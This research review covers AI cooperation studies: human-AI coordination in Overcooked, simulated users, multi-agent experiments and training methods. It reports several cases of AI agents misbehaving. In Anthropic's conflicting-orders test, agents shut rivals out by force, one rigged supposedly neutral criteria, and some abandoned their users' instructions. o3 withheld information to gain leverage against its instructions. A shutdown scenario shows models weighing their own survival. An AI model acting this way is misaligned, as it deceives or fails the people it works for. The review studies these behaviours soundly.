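A team's score does not show whether its members worked together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured cooperation in Overcooked, a video game about making soup, by counting the times one player's action made the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. A handover counted as constructive only if the object ended up in a finished dish and the players were not just passing it back and forth.

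Thirty-six students played with four agents (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, where neither player could make soup alone, the score and the number of constructive handovers rose together (a correlation of 0.81). In the other, where handovers were optional, the correlation was 0.19. COLE's teams scored 76 there with about two constructive handovers per game.

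In the second kitchen, the agents ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of the handovers that people started, compared with about 40 per cent in the first. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a failure to cooperate, which is fair where passing onions is quicker. But two cooks who stay out of each other's way may also be a good team, so a low number of handovers is a bad sign only if more would have helped.

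### Does skill with AI partners carry over to people?

Khatua and colleagues, who built CooperBench, theorise that AI agents need the same coordination abilities to cooperate with people as with each other. If so, developers could measure and train cooperative skill cheaply using only AI agents. CooperBench cannot show whether the theory is correct because it tested only pairs of agents.

The most direct test so far of cooperation between AI systems and people had an unfavorable result. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing abstract figures for each other to pick out of a grid. Each of ten figures came up five times, so partners could settle on names for them. Two people might start with a long description of a figure and end up calling it "ice skater".

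| Pair | Correct in first ten turns | Correct in last ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies and pairs of GPT-5 with a person began equally badly, but only the copies learned to understand each other almost perfectly. GPT-5 could therefore develop shared names for the figures with a copy of itself, but not with a person. One reason may be that it mostly described shapes and angles, whereas people compared the figures to things. When its partner was a person, GPT-5 also reused its successful descriptions no more often than its unsuccessful ones.

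Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as short as a person's, and it began to favour descriptions that had worked. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved slightly but still did clearly worse than pairs of people. Participants rated this version as less helpful and adaptable than human partners, although 59 per cent of them took it for a person.

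The experiment used only one model, now more than a year old, with its reasoning set to low. The task also depends heavily on how the model processes images, so a newer model might do better. But the result shows that a model can cooperate almost perfectly with copies of itself and still cooperate poorly with people.

Some skill learned with artificial partners does carry over to people. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents only with artificial partners that adapted to the agent's behaviour. Each pair had to settle on one of three recipes without talking. When paired with 25 people, these agents succeeded more often than agents trained by rival methods, and people found them more responsive. The supposition of Khatua and colleagues may therefore hold for general abilities, such as noticing that a partner has changed plans, but fail where partners also need to interpret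 the situation the same way.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 of the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that a model able to complete a task alone is not necessarily an effective teammate. The models' partners were also language models, so the ranking might change if people took their place.

Nearly all this evidence comes from settings where the person and the AI want the same outcome. If Ana herself negotiated with Ben's agent, their combined gain would not show whether the agent had taken advantage of her. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes such conflicts of interest between people and AI as largely unexplored. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that communication is one of the strongest aids to cooperation between people, but that researchers have hardly tested whether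 it also helps when one player is an AI.

### Simulated users

Experiments with people are scarce partly because they take a lot of work. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) note in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* that researchers often rebuild the networking, interfaces and data collection for every study. Their free software is meant to spare researchers this work. Many researchers instead use a language model in place of the person. *CollabBench* (2026), for example, uses DeepSeek-V3.1 to simulate teammates with different habits.

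Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well simulated customers substitute for real people by comparing them with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Simulated customers tended to be polite and to give all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

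Simulated users are also poor judges. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18 per cent of the scale. People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, and considered 71 per cent of the conversations that failed it to be successful.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real American ones, using GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated results were wrong in both directions, so researchers could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Tasks that failed in all five simulated runs succeeded 31 per cent of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded in three of the five succeeded only 39 per cent of the time with people. Chance explains some of the first gap, since a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Using a different model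 to play the customer also changed the agent's score by up to 9 points.

The agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted the second group's results less accurately.

Simulated people can also differ from real people in what makes them cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the open models tested either cooperated heavily in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. An agent that practised with these models would not learn how much keeping the same partner matters to people.

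Simulation can even pick the wrong winner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues also tested their four Overcooked agents with copies of themselves and with a program trained to imitate human players. These are the scores from the kitchen where handovers were optional:

| Agent | With a copy | With the imitation | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 |
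| FCP | 60 | 100 | 23 |

Scores may have been lower with people partly because most of the students had never played the game. Their inexperience would not explain why COLE ranked joint last when paired with the imitation but first when paired with people.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The agents tested with people should include some that did badly in simulation, because a developer who had tested only the two that did best with the imitation would have dropped COLE.

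## What tests show about capability and cooperation

In theory, a more capable model should be better at finding mutual gains. Researchers have tested this on successive models, with conflicting results, partly because some tests measure the ability to cooperate and others measure willingness. Newer models do better on most tests of ability. Their willingness to cooperate depends more on which company trained them than on how new they are, and it sometimes changes with a single word in the instructions.

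### Combining what each agent knows

The largest gain in ability appeared in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Four agents running on the same model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. For example, all four might know the same three strengths of one candidate, while each knows a different strength of the other. Each agent would then start out knowing three strengths of the first candidate and only one of the second, although the second has four in total.

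Groups running on Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, chose the better option by majority vote in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups running on other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, and four agents voting at random would do so in 31 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' difficulty was in sharing facts and believing one another. This makes the experiment a good test of ability. Anthropic reports that performance rose with the models' intelligence, although most of the rise came from one model.

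In a related test, an agent made decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Because the scouts were scripted, Mythos 5 could not have succeeded by predicting copies of itself.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used scripted partners. It tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports were out of date or contradictory. In one example, an agent announces that a software update has worked and urges the model to send customers to it, but live readings show the update failing. The model has to check the readings and undo the update. GPT-6 Astra completed 28.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 25.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 22.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 20.8 per cent for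 Sonnet 5.

The differences between models ranked next to each other are within the margin of error, and more than half of the tasks required reading a value from an image, so the scores partly reflect skills other than cooperation. But even leading models failed more than 58 per cent of the closing steps, such as unlocking a shared file or handing the job to the next agent. These steps are easy, and a model that skips them is taking little account of what the next agent needs.

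de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, checked whether models understood when cooperation costs nothing. In their "harmony game", cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated.

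### Agents with conflicting orders

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. It counted an episode as a truce if all three copies agreed to a settlement, as force if one shut the others out, and as passivity if all but one gave up.

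Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes. Most episodes with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or without a settlement. But Mythos agents often shut the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The two losing agents then abandoned their own users' instructions, so the agents cooperated with one another but two of the three people they were working for did not get what they had asked for.

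This experiment measures ability and willingness to cooperate at the same time. All the models quickly misunderstood the situation, assuming that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. But an agent that keeps fighting after learning about the others' orders is unwilling to stop. Anthropic could separate the two by telling the agents at the start that the others had conflicting orders. If the older models then made peace, their main problem would have been understanding.

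Progress was less even when Anthropic set teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 team proposed 980, but few of these became part of the game. Teams of newer models got most of their changes in. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this largely by keeping to their own files. Of the newer models, only Sonnet 5 agents did much work on each other's files. Every team's game was bad, so it is unclear which way of working was better.

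Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from stronger intelligence. Its results on private facts and conflicting orders seem to suggest otherwise, since the most capable model did far better than the oldest ones. The game supports the conclusion better, because Sonnet 5 shared code more successfully than Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more capable class of models. Together, the experiments show that a more capable model is not better at every kind of coordination. They do not show whether capability itself helps, because Anthropic changes many things between models.

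### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found no clear link between capability and cooperation among eight models from 2025. In their experiment, ten copies of a model work together for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces and send copies of their own for free, and they are instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. An agent can collect the pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so ten agents can complete two tasks each every two rounds, or about 200 in total. A simple program that always requested, sent and submitted completed 204.

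OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as the simple program, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. Across the eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and general capability was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so a strong link is still possible.

The method is more informative than the correlation. To separate competence from cooperation, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, software asked for every missing piece and the agents had to decide whether to send it. With automatic replies, software answered every request and the agents had only to ask and submit. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total:

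| Model | Nothing automatic | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but lacked competence at requesting it and submitting tasks. o3 did almost everything right once it no longer had to share, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that it was withholding information. Its private notes support this conclusion, as about 39 per cent of them mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they sent, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks.

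The explanation does not fit o3-mini. When nothing was automated, it answered 95 per cent of requests, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. When software sent the requests, o3-mini also neglected its own work, submitting only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95 per cent. An agent overwhelmed by messages would behave this way even if it were willing to help.

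The o3 case still matters because it shows that a capable model may not cooperate even when it can and has been instructed to. This is a failure of alignment as well as cooperation.

### When cooperating has a price

Many cooperation problems require the parties to give something up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle such a problem, using a public goods game for seven agents. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent and the members share it equally. With seven members, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 / 7) for each token it contributes.

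Agents can also choose between a group without sanctions and one that allows them. Members of the second group get another 20 tokens each round. They can spend one to give another member one token, or spend one to make another member lose three. If all seven agents are in this group, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 52 | – |
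| Nobody contributes | – | 40 |
| Six contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| The same, and each contributor spends one token on punishment | 46.4 | 49.4 |

Without punishment, a free rider earns about 15 tokens more than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. If each of the other players spends one token to punish the free rider, it ends up with less than 52. But each contributor has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others.

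In early 2025, Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o agents contributed 13.7. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through problems at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it.

In one of their own comparisons, by contrast, more reasoning went with larger contributions. o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle setting and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, but this is the only comparison in which the amount of reasoning changes while the model stays the same. Despite contributing more, the agents at the highest setting earned 37 tokens per round, less than if nobody had contributed, because they punished one another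 so much.

The researchers did not tell the agents whether to maximise their own tokens or the group's. The experiment therefore measured what the agents were inclined to do, and a low contribution may show only that a model interpreted the goal as winning tokens for itself.

### Twenty-five models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in 38 games. In the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, these were some of the cooperation rates:

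| Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's small models (two versions of Haiku 4.5) | 39–40% |
| Anthropic's larger models (Sonnet and Opus, 4.5 and 4.6) | 69–72% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, in order of release | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, in order of release | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

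Anthropic's more capable models cooperated more than its less capable ones. Google's newer models also cooperated more than its older ones, but OpenAI's newer small models cooperated less than their predecessors. In coordination games such as the stag hunt, however, all 25 models scored fairly similarly. Affonso concludes that the models have much the same strategic competence, but that each company's training gives its models a different disposition.

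Anthropic's comparison of small and larger models is weak because a difference in partners could account for almost the whole gap between them. The small models played against other models as well as scripted strategies, while the larger ones played only against scripted strategies, once each. How often these models cooperate depends heavily on what their partners do. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. An agent that responded at those rates would cooperate in about 66 per cent of rounds with partners who cooperated 70 per cent of the time, but in only about 40 per cent with partners who cooperated 40 per cent of the time.

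The trends among the small OpenAI and Google models are more reliable, because those models all faced the same range of opponents. The two trends went in opposite directions, even though both companies' models were becoming more capable.

The prisoner's dilemma results of de Melo and colleagues also suggest that disposition explains much of the difference. Their three newer models understood the harmony game perfectly, and each cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the last of 20 rounds with a generous partner, when the partner could no longer retaliate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Defecting in that round earns the agent's owner more, so it does not show a lack of skill.

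### Choices of the newest models

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested three newer models: Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3. In their simulation, an agent earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. In one scenario, an agent with 9 credits chooses between work that pays it 1 credit and its partner nothing, and work that pays it nothing and its partner 100. The agent survives only if it takes the first option, which leaves it with exactly zero credits after upkeep.

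Fable valued a credit for almost any partner as much as one for itself, and it usually accepted its own shutdown to keep a partner running. It was no more generous when future partners would learn of its choices, which suggests it was not trying to earn a reputation. Sol gave a partner's credits equal weight only if the researchers described the partner as its "continuation" or "fork", or as having similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for a "continuation" but almost never did so for a "fork", although the two descriptions differed only in that word.

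In one condition, which also tested ability, Perrault and Wilder told each model that they would run the simulation many times and judge the model by the average credits it earned. Under that rule, an agent could raise its model's score by helping copies of itself. Only Fable began to favour its copies over other partners for this reason. Sol and GLM mostly became less generous and tried to collect credits for themselves.

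Fable and Sol were both recent leading models, so a difference in capability probably does not explain why Fable was much more generous than Sol. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour changes greatly with how a test is framed.

Cooperation can also be a habit that doesn't change with the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each and contributed to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120 units, there was a known chance that everyone would lose their savings. If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 28 (0.7 × 40) when the chance of loss is 30 per cent, but only 8 when it is 80 per cent. The group therefore does better by paying only when the chance of loss is 80 per cent.

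The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five paid about the fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid something even when there was no risk. Several could identify the more profitable choice but hardly changed what they paid. No model consistently chose the most profitable response to scripted partners. In a high-risk game among copies of the same model, agents that habitually pay the fair share would reach the target every time and look like skilled cooperators.

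### Ten thousand agents with one goal

The largest team of agents covered here solved a famous mathematical problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents proved in September that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once on the same unreleased model, and it took 88 hours. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly one message per 48,000 tokens. They seem to have worked mostly alone and reported to each other occasionally.

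The proof shows that a very large team of copies can make progress on an extremely hard problem. But the agents all had the same goal, so they had no conflicts of interest to resolve. OpenAI's staff also did some of the coordinating. They gave different groups different versions of the problem and reassigned agents from other problems to this one. They passed on a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours, and used the coding tool Codex to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others.

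OpenAI has not reported how far the same number of agents would have got without communicating. Anthropic made a similar comparison in a search for security flaws. A team of 45 agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's flaws were outside the code that the independent agents had to search. Excluding those, the team found about five flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, rates that Anthropic considers comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so cooperating may have changed which flaws the agents found more than how efficiently they found them.

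Large teams of copies also risk repeating themselves. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of the project. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.01, averaging the estimates of 10,000 agents is only as accurate as averaging those of 99 independent ones. OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches, which should have reduced this problem.

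### Partners, familiar games and training

Most of these studies tested models with copies of themselves, which can make cooperation look too easy because a model may find a copy's behaviour easy to predict. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), large models always cooperated with their copies and with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but when one of them played with a small model that defected, both ended up defecting. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports that merely telling models they were playing against themselves changed their contributions under five or six of nine pairs of prompts.

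Copies can also make cooperation harder. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered every agent's score. Testing with copies may therefore bias the results in either direction.

Models' familiarity with games mainly weakens the evidence on willingness to cooperate, which relies heavily on the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. A newer model may have been trained on more text about these games or learned what testers expect. How researchers present a game can also change how models rank. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 per cent when it could see 80, while Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in both cases. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation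 LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has models write complete strategies instead of choosing individual moves. The strategies leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

The hardest problem in comparing generations of models is that developers change training data, size and safety training along with capability. Some of these changes concern cooperation directly. OpenAI, for example, has trained agents to work under another agent's direction. Such training may explain why a new generation of models cooperates more, or less, than the previous one.

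De Melo and colleagues tried to isolate one of these changes by reducing how much their newer models could reason before answering. The newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so extra reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. The researchers recommend varying the amount of reasoning while keeping the model fixed, as the comparison of o3-mini's three settings did on a small scale.

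### A study that could settle the question

A developer could get much closer to an answer by taking one partly trained model and continuing to train it only on subjects such as mathematics and programming, not on working with others. The developer would save a copy of the model at several stages. If each copy cooperated better than the last, the developer would know that general capability had caused the improvement.

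The saved copies would need to work with a fixed set of unfamiliar partners, including scripted agents, other companies' models and people. The problems should be new ones. In some, such as Ana's van sale, the parties would have to discover a mutual gain. In others, each would have a reason to defect. The developer would set each problem in three ways, and the results might look like this:

| Share of the possible joint gain achieved | Early stage | Late stage |
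|---|---|---|
| One agent has all the information and decides alone | 60% | 90% |
| Agent works with a partner and has instructions to seek mutual gains | 40% | 80% |
| Agent works with a partner and has ordinary instructions | 35% | 45% |

In this invented example, the loss from having to work with a partner falls from 20 points to 10, so cooperative skill has improved. But the gap between the last two rows grows from 5 points to 35, so the late-stage model leaves much more of its skill unused. A tester who looked only at the last row would see a rise from 35 to 45 per cent and miss both changes. The developer should also report the loss as a share of the single agent's score, because on MAMUBench the choice between points and shares affected which model seemed to cooperate better.

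The case that cooperative skill grows with capability would be strong if the loss from working with a partner shrank at each stage and with every kind of partner. If the loss shrank only with copies of the same model, or stayed the same while the single agent improved, the sceptics would be right. The last two rows could show, separately, whether capability makes models less willing to cooperate. Several developers would need to run the study because their models have differed so much.

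Outside researchers cannot retrain the leading closed models, but they can run the same three tests on the models that companies release. They would need about 29 models, many more than Yadav and colleagues had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between capability and cooperation. They would need more still if many of the models came from the same few companies.

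## Training agents to work with unfamiliar partners

If general capability does not reliably bring cooperative skill, developers can try to train the skill directly. Self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself, takes the fewest resources. It has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but in cooperative games it tends to produce agents that work well with their copies and badly with other partners.

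Suppose two players in separate rooms each pull a left or a right lever, and score 1 point if they pull the same one. An agent training with a copy of itself starts by pulling at random. If the two happen to match on left slightly more often than on right, training reinforces left, and soon both always pull left and score 1. Another developer's agent may settle on right by a similar accident, and the two agents score 0 when paired. Across many independently trained agents, half the pairs match, so the average score is 0.5, the same as pulling at random.

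Researchers call such a habit a convention. Conventions do less harm in chess, because an opponent who makes an unexpectedly bad move only makes it easier to win. In a cooperative example from Carroll, Shah and colleagues' *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), an agent chooses a path that leads to 8 points if its partner makes the best move, but the partner makes another move and they get 1.

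### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a research version of the cooking game Overcooked to study how agents work with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it, and both get the same reward. In one kitchen with two pots, agents trained by playing with copies of themselves used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent kept waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents played as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

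To fix this, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a program to imitate the players, and used it as a practice partner. They then tested the resulting agents with 60 people. In three kitchens, agents that had practised with the imitation did better than the two kinds that had practised only with other agents. In the other two kitchens, they roughly matched the better of those two kinds. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them.

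Even the agents that had practised with the imitation were easily confused. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. They did this even though they had learned every step needed to make more soup.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that agents could not rely on arbitrary conventions. Their method, other-play, needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game without changing anything important, such as swapping left and right. Before each practice game, the software randomly relabels the game for each player. The agent learns the strategy that scores best on average over all the relabellings.

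In the lever game, the agent's left is now its partner's right half the time, so neither lever earns more than 0.5 on average. If the game also has a third lever that pays 0.8 when both players pull it, relabelling can't swap it with the others, because it pays a different amount. A self-play agent will usually end up ignoring the third lever, since 0.8 is less than 1. An other-play agent will choose it, since 0.8 is more than 0.5, and so will any other agent trained in the same way.

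Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so the software shuffled the colours. Self-play agents scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. Other-play raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.3. For agents that also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play, other-play raised that score from 17.7 to 22.1.

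Twenty members of a board game club played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 with agents from other training runs, so playing well with separately trained agents did not guarantee playing well with people.

Other-play needs someone to supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. They got competitive results without using symmetries by training a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one before it.

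Removing symmetries does not remove every arbitrary choice either. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which each player sees the other's first choice. Players who happen to match in the first round can match again if both repeat their choice or if both switch. Both rules are optimal under other-play, but an agent that repeats will not match one that switches.

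Some conventions are also worth keeping. If everyone in a town already pulls the left lever, a newcomer should do the same and score 1, but an other-play agent would pull the third lever and score 0.

### Practising with varied partners

An agent can learn to follow other people's conventions by practising with partners who have different ones. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a two-stage method called fictitious co-play. First they trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting settings. They saved a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end, giving them 96 practice partners. Then they froze these partners and trained a new agent to get the best average score with them. Because the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

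The weaker partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Partner in the test | Practised with all 96 partners | Practised with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with experts has never had to work around a partner who stands still or puts things in the wrong place, as beginners do.

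In an experiment with 114 people, agents trained through fictitious co-play scored higher than agents trained through self-play or with an imitation of human players, and participants preferred them to both. The fictitious co-play agents used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

Beating those methods is a fairly low standard. When the 36 students mentioned earlier tried four agents in a kitchen where handovers were optional, the fictitious co-play agent had the lowest score. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complicated game might need unrealistically many training partners.

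Later researchers tried to make the practice partners more useful instead of adding more of them. Training runs that differ only in their random starting points may arrive at similar conventions, so *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) rewards partners for being incompatible with one another. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, teams with the resulting agent scored higher than teams with an expert human partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated partners to generate new ones, then uses a small amount of human data to make the generated partners more like people. This method outperformed fictitious co-play even when both started from the same simulated partners.

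### Changing the task as well as the partner

All these agents trained in the same kitchen where they would later work. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that training on many layouts might force an agent to learn more general habits, and that self-play might then be good enough. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent practises only with itself, but the task changes every game, and training maximises its average score over all the tasks.

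The first experiment used a simple game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must move to different green squares. If the squares are always in the same place, self-play agents can settle on a convention that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails when a new partner has learned the reverse. If the squares move every game, that convention is often useless. A rule such as going to the nearer square works in many more positions, and a separately trained agent is more likely to have learned it too. Agents trained with moving squares scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, where perfect play would have scored 0.955. A fictitious co-play agent, trained with the squares fixed, coped with new partners but failed when the squares moved.

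For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. People scored higher with agents trained on these kitchens than with agents trained on varied partners. They also rated the kitchen-trained agents as better to cooperate with than any alternative.

But a rule can work everywhere and still be arbitrary, like always going to the goal furthest left. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a grid version of the lever game, in which both players had to stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha's method coped with new goal positions, but their scores fell when they also had a new partner.

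Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several partners by self-play across many kitchens and saves a copy of each at early, middle and late stages of training. It then trains a new agent with these frozen copies, again across many kitchens. In the game with two goals, the new agent scored about twice as high as one trained with Jha's method when both the partner and the positions were new.

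The methods so far differ mainly in what they average over. In the table, S(A, B, m) is the team's average score when agent A works with partner B on task m:

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-play | S(A, A, m) on one task |
| Other-play | Average of S(A, relabelled A, m) over relabellings, on one task |
| Fictitious co-play | Average of S(A, P, m) over frozen partners P, on one task |
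| Cross-environment cooperation | Average of S(A, A, m) over many tasks |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Average of S(A, P, m) over frozen partners and many tasks |

Zhang and colleagues' agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can do well only if it anticipates what its partner will do. Without this prediction task, it did worse with unfamiliar agents. The full agent seems to judge how skilled its partner is. In one situation, one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. The agent put its onion in the nearer pot and left the last one to its partner when that partner was skilled, but tended to walk to the other pot and fill it itself when the partner was weak.

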